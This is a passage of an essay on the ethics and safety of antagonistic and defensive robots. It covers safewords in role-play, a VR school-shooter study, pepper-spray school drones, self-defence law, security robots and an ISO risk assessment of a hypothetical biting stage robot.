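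The problem is harder when the machine's role is to ignore protests, as in a role-play with a bully, because "stop" may be part of the scene. The usual solution is a safeword, a signal with no meaning inside the game, and Cai and colleagues recommend an emergency stop of this kind. A separate, simple program should detect the safeword. If the model playing the bully handles it instead, its instructions to resist may affect whether it stops.

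A frightened person may forget the word, so the machine must also deal with ambiguous protests. Suppose p is the probability that the person really wants to stop, H the harm of continuing if they do, and c the cost of a needless pause if they don't. Pausing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (c + H)

If continuing against someone's will is 50 times as bad as pausing needlessly, the machine should pause whenever the probability that the person wants to stop exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. It can drop the character's voice, ask plainly whether the person wants to go on, and continue only after a yes. Nobody can measure the ratio of harms precisely, but the threshold stays low for any plausible value.

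### A trainer and a vulnerable user

An exercise robot's owner might tell it to refuse requests for a rest, then ask for one halfway through a set of squats. The robot has a reason to object, since the owner foresaw this moment and wanted to be pushed through it. But the owner now has information they lacked when they gave the instruction, such as a sharp pain in the knee, so the earlier agreement can't bind them.

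The robot may still say "two more", because the owner can ignore it and sit down. A treadmill that doesn't slow down when asked, or an arm that doesn't take the weight back, removes that choice. The robot should also stop encouraging the owner at any mention of pain or dizziness. Yang and colleagues suggest using the same robot in physiotherapy clinics, but this would need more care, because a patient who fears losing treatment may accept a harsh trainer without wanting one. This is close to what Sarathy and colleagues call reluctant consent.

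A harsh chatbot is harder to make safe. Suppose a depressed man sets one to insult him every night. He is an adult, has read the warnings and can close the chat at any time. But his wish for insults may come from the illness, and asking whether he feels ready does little to protect him if he believes he deserves them. Valid consent requires mental capacity, which children and severely confused people lack. Depression alone doesn't usually remove that capacity, so his consent would probably be legally valid.

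The protection therefore has to come from limits on the machine. Consent is no defence to some crimes. Sarathy and colleagues cite Massachusetts law, under which a victim's agreement doesn't excuse assault with a dangerous weapon. Likewise, a chatbot could refuse to tell any user that they are worthless or should hurt themselves, whatever they have agreed to. Cai and colleagues also want antagonism to stay within what the user chose, so that someone who asks for criticism of their ideas doesn't get attacks on their identity.

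Such limits are less reliable for words than for foam bats. Yang and colleagues could cap the output of the robot's controller, but nobody can cap the effect of a sentence, because it depends on the reader. The coming-out assistant is the most difficult case because its users would include minors, whose consent may not be valid, and the practice would work only if the abuse were realistic. If it is worth building at all, a youth counsellor should probably be present during the practice, and the model behind it should not be public.

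### Bad design with an excuse

A sceptic can object that designers could excuse almost any fault as antagonism, for example by saying that a wobbly desk challenges the artist or that an unhelpful chatbot builds resilience. UnsTable is open to this objection because its movements followed a timer and its makers counted changes to the drawings as a sign of creative exploration.

Benford and colleagues reply that discomfort has to be a deliberate means to some benefit. Because intention is easy to claim, a stricter test is to remove the discomfort and see whether the benefit disappears. The fencing robot passes this test because there is no game without an opponent. LaPenna's hand injury does not, since padding over the frame would have prevented it without changing the fight. Judging UnsTable and Debbie Downer requires comparing them with a still desk and a polite critic, respectively.

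The test also identifies designs that benefit only the owner. A subscription service might use a chatbot that argues with customers who try to cancel, and call this a healthy challenge to their decision. The customers did not ask for the argument, and without it they would have cancelled sooner.

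## Robots that confront an attacker

A robot that protects someone from an attacker acts against a person who never agreed to deal with it. Stopping an assault doesn't require the attacker's consent, but without that consent the robot's use has to be justified in another way, usually by the right to defend other people.

Some of the robots only distract or obstruct an attacker, which makes them non-benign. Others can ram people or spray them with pepper gel. These are partly meant to hurt an attacker, so they are malign by the definition used so far, even when their use is justified.

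### A school shooting in virtual reality

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) describes an experiment on a robot that would delay a school shooter until the police arrived. McClurg and his colleague Alan Wagner, of Pennsylvania State University, imagine that schools would already own the robot for another job, such as cleaning, and that an alarm would activate it.

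The 150 participants were students and university staff with an average age of 23.5. All were men, because nearly all school shooters are male. Each spent five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre. The researchers told them to shoot as many of the simulated people as possible and counted the victims.

Each of the five groups had 30 people. In four of the groups, a robot on each floor tried to interfere. An aggressive robot drove to where its software predicted the participant would be in five seconds, while a passive one followed five metres behind. Some robots also used a siren and flashing lights, with or without smoke.

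| Robot | Distraction | Average victims | Compared with no robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive | Only its presence | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive | Siren and lights | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive | Siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive | Siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The 47 per cent reduction remains statistically significant after a correction for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. The average reduction across all four robots, about 26 per cent, is not quite significant after the same correction (p = 0.057).

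Most of the benefit seems to have come from the smoke. Adding it to the aggressive robot's siren and lights reduced the number of victims by 36 per cent, whereas adding the siren and lights to a bare robot made no significant difference. Participants spent about 10 per cent of their time looking at the aggressive robot when it had smoke and 13 per cent when it had only the siren and lights. The smoke therefore probably worked more by hiding the victims than by drawing attention to the robot. A smoke machine fixed to the ceiling might have provided much of the same benefit, but the experiment didn't include one.

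It is also unclear where the comparison group came from. The paper says in one place that the figures without a robot came from an earlier study, and in another that the researchers assigned all 150 people to groups at random. If the figures did come from an earlier study, other differences between the two studies may explain part of the effect.

It is much less certain how far the results apply to a real attack. Participants said they took the task seriously (4.35 out of 5), and the same researchers had earlier found that role-players resembled real attackers in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. This evidence supports using the simulation for attacks without a robot, but it can't show how a real attacker would respond to one, because there is no real case of a robot confronting an attacker to compare.

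The simulated robots also had perfect information about the shooter's location, and their sensors and motors never failed. The simulated pupils ran or hid according to a script. McClurg leaves to future work whether smoke would slow real pupils' escape, so the victim count omits a harm the robot itself might cause.

### Which kinds of force people accept

Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, asked members of the public about robots that use force to protect someone. They showed eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in which an attacker attacked a victim and a defender intervened. The defender was a man, a humanoid robot or a driverless car, and the attacker was a man or a humanoid robot. Viewers rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis used answers from 299 people in Japan and 249 in the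 United States.

In both countries, people were most willing to accept a robot that pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force. They were least willing to accept a robot that used lethal force itself, or a car that pushed an unarmed man away. Acceptance fell below the middle of the scale only for the car, and only in Japan.

Japanese viewers preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot, while Americans showed no significant preference. Americans were more accepting than Japanese viewers of a robot that used lethal force, but less accepting of one that pushed or disarmed an armed attacker. Japanese viewers accepted force more readily when the attacker was a robot.

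The differences between countries are less reliable than those between videos. Women made up about half of the people recruited in Japan but under a third of those in the United States. The researchers also discarded 58 of the 307 American responses as invalid, but five of the 304 Japanese ones.

A more basic limitation is that the videos showed only clear-cut cases. Viewers could see who the attacker was, the defender always stopped him, and nobody else was nearby. The study therefore shows that people accept a defensive robot that makes no mistakes. A ninth video in which the robot pushed the wrong man would have tested how much that acceptance depends on the robot being right.

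### Self-defence law

In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) describe any act of self-defence with three terms: the threat, the protector and the protectee. When a woman fights off a mugger, the triple is (human, human, self). If a passer-by fights him off for her, it is (human, human, other). When a man kicks away a delivery robot because he thinks it is about to run him over, the triple is (robot, human, self), the case they analyse in detail. They leave robots as protectors to future work, but the notation extends easily to (human, robot, other), in which a robot protects someone from a human attacker.

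American law varies from state to state, but the defence generally depends on three tests:

- **Imminence:** The harm must be happening or about to happen. Force used as a precaution, or after the danger has passed, doesn't qualify.
- **Necessity:** Nothing milder would prevent the harm. Zhu and colleagues don't list this as a separate test, but Cooney and colleagues include it when they limit a robot's force to cases in which the victim can't safely retreat.
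- **Proportionality:** The force must suit the threat. A punch doesn't normally justify a lethal response.

A person who mistakenly believes there is a threat can still be justified in acting to protect someone, but only if the belief is reasonable. It is harder to say when a robot's mistake is reasonable, because a robot has no common sense to appeal to. One workable standard is whether its makers had good reason to trust its judgement in that kind of situation.

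The law also treats robots as property, with no right to preserve themselves, so someone who reasonably feels threatened by a robot may destroy it even if the threat is fairly slight. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that quietly follows a tired person home at night, keeping a distance it was programmed to treat as polite, and then speeds up to overtake. The robot has followed its own rules, but a frightened walker who hits it may be within the law.

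### A man in the doorway

Suppose a humanoid caretaker robot sees, through a glass door, a man beating a woman in the lobby of an apartment building. A second man is standing in the doorway, and the robot must decide whether to push past him.

The triple for the man who is beating her is (human, robot, other), and the harm is plainly imminent. The man in the doorway is not the threat, so if he is frozen with fright, self-defence law gives the robot no grounds to use force on him. The robot would need a separate justification, namely that a small harm to him prevents a much greater one to her. Many legal systems recognise such a defence, but courts apply it narrowly.

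The answer changes if he spreads his arms and tells the robot to stay out of it, because he is now helping the attacker. Necessity still requires the robot to use milder means if they might work in time. It can sound an alarm and tell him to move, and if the noise makes the attacker run away, the robot no longer has a reason to push. But it doesn't have to work through a long list of alternatives while the beating continues.

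A slow, steady push is proportionate to what the woman is suffering, but throwing the attacker down a flight of steps would not be. Pushing him near the door frame risks trapping him against it. The ISO clamping limit for the chest, 140 newtons, is not legally binding in a lobby, but it is a sensible rough maximum for how hard the robot presses.

In a second triple, (robot, human, self), the man in the doorway is the protector. If he hasn't noticed the beating, he sees only a humanoid coming at him, and he may be justified in breaking it. If he does, the robot can't claim to be defending itself. It can reduce the danger to everyone by saying what it has seen and what it is about to do, so legibility matters even when the robot is no longer friendly.

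If the robot only needs to get through the door to empty the bins, nobody is under threat, so pushing people is not justified. It can ask them to step aside, as any other cleaning robot would.

### Drones in American schools

Some American schools now have machines that can use force, though people control them remotely. The Austin startup Campus Guardian Angel, also known as Mithril Defense, keeps small drones in boxes around a school. When a teacher raises the alarm, pilots in Texas fly them at the attacker. Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) reported that Deltona High School in Florida was the first to try them. At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to have them in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026).

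The company aims for its drones to reach an attacker within 15 seconds and stop the attack within a minute, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram a person at 60 miles per hour, but they have never faced a real shooter.

Lawmakers have so far done more to fund the drones than to regulate them. Florida and Georgia each approved about $550,000 for trials, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026). In May 2026 the US House Appropriations Committee also recommended letting schools spend certain federal safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems".

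These trials can't show whether the drones stop shootings, because school shootings are too rare. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a Washington Post count of 435 since 1999, or about 16 a year. With more than 100,000 schools in the country, an average school would have one less than once in 6,000 years, and a group of nine schools less than once in 600. Florida plans to record violent incidents and response times, and to ask pupils, parents and staff whether they feel safer, which they easily could even if the drones don't make them safer.

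The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, also expects the drones to deter attackers, because they would know they faced pain and prison instead of a moment of power. That may deter some of them, but many school shooters die during their attacks, as McClurg notes, and someone who expects to die has little reason to fear prison.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for a defensive robot starts from the right that people already have to protect others. A machine can reach an attacker before the police do, without risking an officer's life. So it should be allowed to use the force that a human rescuer could use, provided that four things are true:

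1. The machine or its operator can identify the attacker.
2. Its force can be kept proportionate.
3. Nobody else is exposed to that force.
4. The machine has no life of its own to protect, so it has no need to make the mistakes that frightened people make.

**Identifying the attacker** is difficult mainly because real attacks are rare. If each school raised one false alarm every ten years, false alarms would outnumber real shootings by more than 600 to one. Even if operators recognised 99 per cent of them as false, they would still send drones to about six false alarms for each real shooting.

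Operators check with police officers at the school and listen to how the teacher sounds. Khristof Oborski, the company's tactical operations director, told The Colorado Sun that frantic screaming is a strong sign of a real emergency. But a teacher who mistakes a firework for a gunshot also believes there is an emergency, and may scream just as loudly.

A drone launched in response to a false alarm need not hurt anyone, because the pilot can still look before striking. But Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might mistake a fleeing pupil or a police officer for the shooter.

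Weighing expected harms alone would excuse such mistakes too easily. If stopping a real attacker prevents 19 times as much harm as ramming an innocent person causes, the calculation used for ambiguous protests in a role-play favours ramming whenever the target is more than 5 per cent likely to be the attacker. A pilot who followed this rule could ram people who were very probably innocent. The law forbids that by requiring a reasonable belief, and a defensive robot needs the same restriction.

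**Proportionate force** is easier to achieve, in principle, because an operator can choose between several levels. Oborski said in an AFP report published by Dawn that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators first try to talk to the child through the drone's radio. If the child is already shooting, they go straight to ramming or pepper gel. The Washington Times (2025) described a similar sequence that begins with an order to drop the weapon. These procedures follow the tests of necessity and proportionality quite closely.

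The highest level is severe, however. A drone weighing 2.5 pounds (1.13 kilograms) at 60 miles per hour (26.8 metres per second) carries ½ × 1.13 × 26.8², or about 400 joules, of kinetic energy. That is about 170 times the energy the ISO model allowed for a blow to an adult's abdomen, though not all of it would go into the body. Marston said of the result, "You probably don't die." This force is proportionate against somebody who is killing children, since the police could lawfully shoot him. But if the target were a teenager with a toy gun, it would injure him terribly for no reason, so the second premise depends heavily on the first.

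The least plausible premise is that **nobody else is exposed**. During an attack, a school is full of people running and hiding, and smoke, sirens and pepper gel affect anyone close enough. Rescuers are exposed too, and McClurg warns that a robot could obstruct them. Pupils haven't agreed to this, and their parents may not know about it. One mother near Atlanta learned from television that the state had approached her child's school about the drones, though she was willing to give them a chance.

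In 2022, the company Axon stopped developing a drone with a Taser after many members of its ethics board resigned. Those members feared that the drone would stun innocent pupils or that hackers would misuse it.

Being exposed to pepper gel is much better than being shot, which is a good argument for the drones during a real attack. That argument doesn't address false alarms, or the chance that somebody misuses a system that stays in a school for decades.

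Having no life to protect is an advantage for a robot. Courts make allowances for people who misjudge a danger while afraid for their lives. A robot can be hit first without anyone being hurt, and a remote pilot in Texas is in no danger either, so both can wait until the threat is clearer. But any harm caused by the delay falls on the victim. Having no life to protect therefore supports patience when only the robot is at risk, but gives much less guidance when a child is.

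Because the pilot works at a distance, neither the robot nor the pilot can claim to have acted out of fear for their own safety, so the company should answer for mistakes that a court might forgive in a terrified teacher. Distance may also cause new mistakes. Cooney and colleagues cite a United Nations report that warned of a "Playstation" mentality among people who use force through a screen.

The argument is strongest when an attack is under way, the attacker is alone and in plain view, and a person makes the decision. Robots that only distract can be used with less certainty than robots that injure, because their mistakes do less harm. Even if the argument is sound, schools may have better uses for their money. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad he would first ask a school whether it had done everything else that is far more likely to prevent deaths.

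### Security robots and people who are merely unwanted

Security robots rarely meet an attacker; most of the people they meet are passing by, sheltering or loitering. In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, hired a K5, an egg-shaped security robot made by Knightscope, to patrol the pavements around its premises, where homeless people had been camping. The charity's president said there were fewer tents and car break-ins after the robot arrived. Critics accused the charity of using the robot to drive homeless people away. The charity denied this and said it wanted to protect its staff and visitors from crime. The city threatened to fine the charity up to $1,000 a day for running the robot on the pavement without a permit, and the charity gave it up that December.

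The charity's worry about crime was legitimate, but self-defence can't justify using a robot against people in tents. Somebody asleep on a pavement threatens no one, so there is no attacker, and the tests of imminence, necessity and proportionality can't be applied. The charity may ask people to leave its own land, but it doesn't own the public pavement outside.

The K5 used no force. If it did clear the tents, it did so by making people uncomfortable, though its defenders could say that a camera on wheels harms nobody. Some engineers propose similar small penalties for pedestrians who block driverless cars, but a pedestrian can avoid the penalty by stepping back onto the kerb, while a homeless person has to pack up and find somewhere else to sleep. The K5 also imposed the same discomfort on everyone in the street, whether they were breaking into a car or resting.

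In 2008, a security robot outside an American bar shot water at loiterers, as Cooney and colleagues note. Some later machines could do more harm. AnBot, which the Chinese authorities tested at an airport, carries a stun gun. The law professor Elizabeth Joh expects autonomous security robots to be better than spring guns, old traps that fired at anyone who touched a wire, because the robots will have some ability to distinguish a deadly threat from an innocent mistake or a petty crime. Being better than a spring gun is a low standard, and this ability helps a loiterer only if the robot's owner wants the robot to use it.

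American security robots have mostly watched and recorded. Proof News counted at least 21 deployments of such systems over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out* reported that police in Dublin, Ohio, retired a K5 from a parking garage after less than a year, during which it had led to no arrests or citations. A robot that deterred every thief would have the same record, so this doesn't prove that the K5 failed.

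Police in DeKalb County, Georgia, have had more success with robots owned by private businesses. The robots recently led to the arrest of a murder suspect, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026). Police use them to monitor incidents in real time, which doesn't require the robots to confront anyone.

Knightscope found that its robots didn't need to be confrontational even when people harassed them. Children used to swarm around one that patrolled outside a library, blocking its path and forming a human chain. The company's chief executive, William Santana Li, says in *Next-gen robots* (Juang, 2017) that Knightscope solved this by programming the robot to stop, turn off its lights and sound, and do nothing. After a couple of minutes the children got bored and left.

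## A risk assessment for a robot that could bite

Knightscope made its robot safe among children by programming it to do nothing. Doing nothing would ruin a performance like the one Granjon planned for Wild Robot Coy-B, which was to learn from a performer on stage and might bite. A designer of such a robot can try the standard engineering method for judging whether a machine is safe enough. The example below uses a hypothetical robot and illustrative figures.

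### The method

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), better known as ISO 12100, sets out the general method for all machines. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. The designer takes five steps in order:

1. Set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that is easy to predict.
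2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate the risk from each hazard.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, then go through the steps again if necessary.

The fifth step has an order of preference. The designer first changes the machine itself, for example by fitting a weaker motor, and then adds guards and protective devices. Warnings and instructions come last because a warning works only if somebody notices it and acts on it in time.

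The 2010 edition is still current. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that two drafts of a successor were not approved. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) lists the ballot on a third draft as opening on 20 July 2026.

ISO 12100 provides little guidance on fear or humiliation unless they damage someone's health. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, fills some of this gap. According to the British standards body BSI (2023), the current edition covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. The revision also updated parts of the guide to help users identify ethical risks.

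In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) used the 2016 edition, which lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of trust, and defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. They tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary talking teddy bear, and rated each risk as high, medium or low. A child might believe that the bear had feelings for her, so they proposed that it never say things like "I like you". Parents might rely too much on its remote childminding function, a risk they considered so dangerous that they suggested removing the function.

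A designer who follows either standard must therefore be prepared to give up a feature, and in a robot like Coy-B the gripper is the obvious candidate.

### Setting the limits

The hypothetical robot weighs 25 kilograms and moves on wheels. It has a 0.7-metre arm with a gripper at the end, and its program rewards it for new experiences, as in *Accomplice*. In the first design, it can drive at 1.5 metres per second, and its steel gripper closes with a force of 400 newtons. It will perform with one adult on an eight-by-six-metre stage, before an audience of 100, for two hours on each of three evenings.

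The intended use includes following, touching and gripping the performer. Predictable misuse includes a performer teasing the robot for effect, a spectator throwing something to it and a child climbing onto the stage. The assessment also has to cover rehearsals and breaks, when people near the robot may be less careful because they think the performance isn't under way.

ISO asks designers to reduce risk as far as practicable and ranks safety above a machine's ability to perform its function. A strict assessor would therefore ask why the robot needs a gripper that can hurt anyone. The designer can reply that a painful bite is part of the robot's function, but then has to find the weakest bite that still serves that purpose.

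The draft revision might make this easier to defend. It introduces the term "tolerable risk" for the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, within the law. A theatre with a willing adult on stage is a different context from a factory. But according to IBF Solutions, the French labour ministry objected that a diagram in the draft would let designers use tolerable risk to bypass the required steps for reducing risk. The objection applies to this robot too, because its designers could easily use art as an excuse for keeping the steel gripper.

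### Six hazards

Designers usually estimate the probability of harm from how often people are exposed to a hazard, how likely something is to go wrong, and whether people could still avoid the harm. The table describes the first design and then the remedies.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Chance of avoidance | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinch | Broken finger or lost eye | Performer, many times an hour | Good if the gripper is in view, poor from behind | Weak grip, blunt rubber teeth, goggles |
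| Collision | Injured leg or a fall | Performer, several times an hour | Good when standing, poor when lying down | Lower speed, foam bumper, weak drive motors |
| Pursuit | Panic or exhaustion | Performer, at any time | Good in the open, poor in a corner | Robot slower than a walk, two exits, time limit |
| Startle | Fall or sprain | Performer often, front rows sometimes | Very poor, since flinching is a reflex | Level floor, limit on noise, advance notice |
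| Harm to a spectator | Any of the injuries above | Rare while people stay seated | Poor for children and people who move slowly | Solid barrier beyond the robot's reach, staff |
| Distress after the show | Shame, poor sleep or lasting fear | Performer, a few spectators | Fair if somebody notices early | Honest publicity, a talk afterwards, freedom to cancel |

Suppose the performer's hand comes within reach of the gripper 60 times an hour, the gripper closes one time in ten, and the performer pulls away in time on four out of five of those occasions. That gives roughly 60 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.2 pinches an hour, or about seven over the three evenings. With that many pinches, the robot has to be designed so that each one is minor.

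Designers can base such a pinch on the contact limits for industrial robots. For the hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows a clamping force of up to 140 newtons and, on the back of the hand, a pressure of about 200 newtons per square centimetre. A gripper that closes with 60 newtons on rubber ridges with a contact area of 0.3 square centimetres just reaches that pressure. Because the pressure limits come from tests of pain, the bite would hurt most people, but its force would be less than half the 140-newton limit, which is meant to prevent injury.

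With sharp teeth, the same 60 newtons could pierce the skin, because a steel point with a contact area of one square millimetre would exert a pressure of 6,000 newtons per square centimetre. *Biting Machine*, Granjon's page on the toothed vehicle from 2009, describes metal teeth that clattered as the vehicle moved. The clatter is worth keeping because it lets the performer hear where the mouth is.

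Speed and padding matter most for collisions. Under the ISO formula for contact speed, a rigid robot of this weight may hit a shin at no more than about 0.25 metres per second. A soft foam bumper that compresses by five centimetres raises the limit to nearly 0.9. The designer therefore adds the bumper and caps the speed at 0.8 metres per second, well below walking pace. The drive motors can push with no more than 100 newtons, so that the force on a leg trapped against a wall stays below the clamping limit of 130.

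The remaining hazards are partly ethical. According to an abstract of the earlier edition of BS 8611 on StandICT.eu, most physical hazards also bring psychological ones, through fear and stress. Publicity can also deceive people. After these changes, it would be false for a poster to warn that the robot could maim people or to call it harmless. The poster can truthfully say that the robot may pinch hard enough to hurt.

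### Hazards that nobody listed

A table like this lists only the hazards somebody thought of. ISO assumes, with suitable caution, that any hazard will eventually lead to harm unless someone takes protective measures, but a designer can take specific measures only against a listed hazard. ISO's definition includes hazards that appear unexpectedly, such as an explosion or an unintended start, though an engineer can name these in advance too.

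A robot that seeks novelty is harder to assess, because it succeeds by doing what it hasn't done before. If it strings together five movements from a set of 20, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. Each may be harmless or dangerous depending on where the performer is standing.

The standards mention this problem but don't solve it. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). That category is too broad for anyone to estimate its severity. The draft of ISO 12100 adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to what designers must consider when they identify hazards. But its list of example hazards has hardly changed, and IBF Solutions warns that readers hoping for specific guidance on AI will be disappointed.

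Rehearsals can't fill the gap either. If harmful events occur at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T. After 100 rehearsal hours without harm, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below three per 100 hours. At that rate, there would still be a 16 per cent chance of at least one harmful event in six hours of performance. The calculation also assumes that the robot stays the same, but a robot that keeps learning changes slightly from one evening to the next.

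A more imaginative search can at least find more hazards. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from safety engineering in which a group applies guide words to each function of a machine and asks "what if?" The seven guide words are more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. The researchers tried the method on Ari, a humanoid for people's homes that would offer a video call when it judged that someone felt lonely. Using "more", they imagined that Ari misjudges a person's mood and that the person, trusting the robot, begins to doubt their own feelings. BS 8611 includes other hazards they found, such as deception and dehumanisation, but not this one.

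The trial is weak evidence that the method works, because the five participants were the paper's own authors and no other group tried to list hazards without guide words. The method still takes little effort to use. With "more", a user might think of the gripper failing to let go, and with "in addition", of it swinging round while holding something. The least obvious hazard comes from "never". If the robot doesn't bite anyone on the first two evenings, the performer may grow careless and put their face near it on the third.

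Guide words are less useful for an open-ended robot as a whole, though, because they describe departures from what the user expects, and nobody has firm expectations of a machine that can invent its own behaviour. They work better on parts such as the wheels, arm and gripper, whose functions are known.

A robot that doesn't learn can also have hazards that nobody can list. Winfield and colleagues assessed a real toy called Purrble, a plush animal that calms down when a child strokes it. It can vibrate and squeak but can't move about, and its software never changes. For example, a counter goes up by one point for a stroke and down by 20 if someone turns the toy upside down. Everything Purrble can do would fit on a sheet of paper. Even so, the researchers found too many ways it might affect a foster family or an already tense home, and left these out of their assessment.

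### Limiting the body

One answer is to limit what the robot's body can do instead of listing its behaviours. The designer assumes the worst possible program and works out how much damage it could do with this body. A 25-kilogram robot moving at 0.8 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 25 × 0.8², or 8 joules. None of the 3.2 million sequences can make it hit anyone with more kinetic energy than that, although the motors could add a steady push.

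Limits on the robot work only if it can't learn to get around them. Small motors, low gearing, mechanical stops on the arm and a separate circuit that the learning program can't alter all meet this condition, but a speed limit inside the program that the robot is rewriting does not.

Limits on force, speed, mass and reach address many of the hazards in the table. They make pinches and collisions tolerable and keep the arm away from the audience. They also protect against some behaviour that nobody foresaw, such as throwing. If the gripper moves at no more than 1 metre per second and releases an object 1 metre above the floor, the object lands less than half a metre away.

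But these limits cover only the energy that the robot supplies, and it can also release energy from other objects. A five-kilogram lamp on a two-metre stand releases about 98 joules when it falls, 12 times the robot's own energy, and a gentle push may be enough to topple it. The robot might also catch a scarf or microphone cable and drive off. A pull of 100 newtons is tolerable on a padded leg but could be fatal around the neck.

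*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that knocks away an elderly person's cane while cleaning the aisles of a shop. The person falls, though the robot may never have touched them. The paper concludes that danger depends on both the object and how vulnerable the person is.

The designer therefore has to limit what is on the stage as well as what the robot can do. Nothing on the stage should be tall, hot, sharp or breakable, and the performer should wear no cords or loose scarves. The robot may invent a new way to use an object, but only if the object is there. This approach again relies on a list, but a stagehand can check this one by eye before each show.

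People's reactions to the robot can also cause harm. A spectator may rush to help a performer who is only acting, and trip over the barrier. A startled performer may step backwards onto a crew member. Limits on the robot's motors will not prevent these reactions, but staff can plan for the more likely ones.

Physical limits on a robot reduce fear less than they reduce other harms. A robot that slowly follows somebody round a stage for two hours stays within every limit on force and speed, but could still be terrifying. Fear has no unit of measurement, so the designer can't set a maximum level, but can limit how long it lasts, for example by stopping the robot for a break every 20 minutes.

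### What dancers learned from robot arms

Somatic safety is an approach in which people learn a robot's risks partly through their own bodies. Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues developed it with professional dancers, some of whom had disabilities and danced with prostheses (*Somatic Safety*, 2025). In three-day workshops, the dancers improvised with two robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and another responded to the second arm, which copied the first.

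The arms had a safety feature that locked them when they moved too fast or too far, which often ended a dance abruptly. The dancers wiggled the arm to find the limit, much as they might test a human partner, but they never learned to sense it reliably. Benford and colleagues suggest that robots should instead resist more and more as they approach a limit. For a robot like Coy-B, limiting speed with a weak motor avoids the interruption caused by a cut-out that shuts the robot down.

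The dancers became skilled enough to turn their backs on a moving arm. In one improvisation, the arm touched a dancer's back and she ducked away. The colleague holding the emergency button was visibly worried but did not press it, because she trusted the dancer and thought she was taking the risk deliberately. Afterwards, the dancer said it was one of her best moments with the robot.

The most dangerous moment came before a dance, while the team was testing a movement. A dancer was leaning back on cushions with her prostheses off when the team mistakenly played one arm's recorded movements on the other arm. The arms looked identical, but the space around them differed. The arm came close to her thigh before a colleague pressed the button. The cushions, which the team had added for safety, may have made it harder for her to get away.

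These arms did not learn, but an ordinary mix-up still made them behave unexpectedly. The lesson for the hypothetical show is to test the robot only when nobody is within its reach, and to leave the performer a clear way out during the performance.

The dancers' experience is also a reason to let the performer feel the gripper before opening night. One dancer said she hadn't known what being hit by a robot felt like, which made the consequences hard to judge. The crew could close the gripper on the performer's hand at 10 newtons, then 20, and so on up to 60. The performer would learn more from this than from a written warning, and their consent would be better informed.

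Somatic safety has two weaknesses in this setting. It protects the performer but not a spectator who has never touched the robot. It also works best with a partner that behaves consistently. People can learn to handle dogs and horses, which also learn, because an animal's temperament seldom changes overnight, but a reprogrammed robot may behave differently at the next rehearsal. The designer could limit how much the program changes between rehearsals, or let the performer spend an hour with the robot after each change.

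The study gives better evidence of how skill develops than of how much that skill improves safety. The team chose its three examples from 60 video clips and did not compare its dancers with others who had only a briefing. Benford and colleagues present bodily practice as an addition to ordinary risk assessment, and they also used safety briefings and emergency buttons.

### Four things to keep fixed

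A designer can give up comfort and still keep several features fixed, including a working stop control. In the dance study, the colleague pressed the stop button about two seconds after the arm suddenly turned towards the dancer. A gripper moving at 1 metre per second covers the robot's whole reach in 0.7 seconds. Pressing the button will therefore usually be too late to prevent a bite, although it can end one, so the force limit must be low enough that a bite does no harm.

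The designer should also consider what happens after someone presses the button. The dancers' arm froze when the power went off. A gripper that froze would keep hold of a trapped finger, so it should have a spring that opens it whenever the power goes off. The performer needs a button too, since nobody else can feel how hard the robot is gripping. The colleague in the study wasn't sure that she had pressed hers properly, so everyone who holds a button should practise pressing it.

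Keeping the audience separate is the easiest measure to justify, because spectators came only to watch. A solid barrier two metres beyond the robot's furthest reach hardly changes the encounter on stage.

Any harm should also be reversible. An eye injury, unlike a bruise, may not heal, so the performer wears goggles and doesn't lie down while the motors are on. The same applies to embarrassment. If the robot tears off the performer's trousers, the feeling might pass by the next morning, but a spectator's video could stay online for years. The theatre could ban spectators from filming and let the performer decide which recordings to release.

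Finally, Winfield and colleagues recommend fitting RoboTed with a secure data logger that keeps a record of its last few hours of actions, because nobody could properly investigate an accident without one. For a learning robot, the log should also include regular copies of the program, since the program may have changed between the accident and the investigation. After the kick in Urumqi, a log could have shown whether a person or the software had started the movement.

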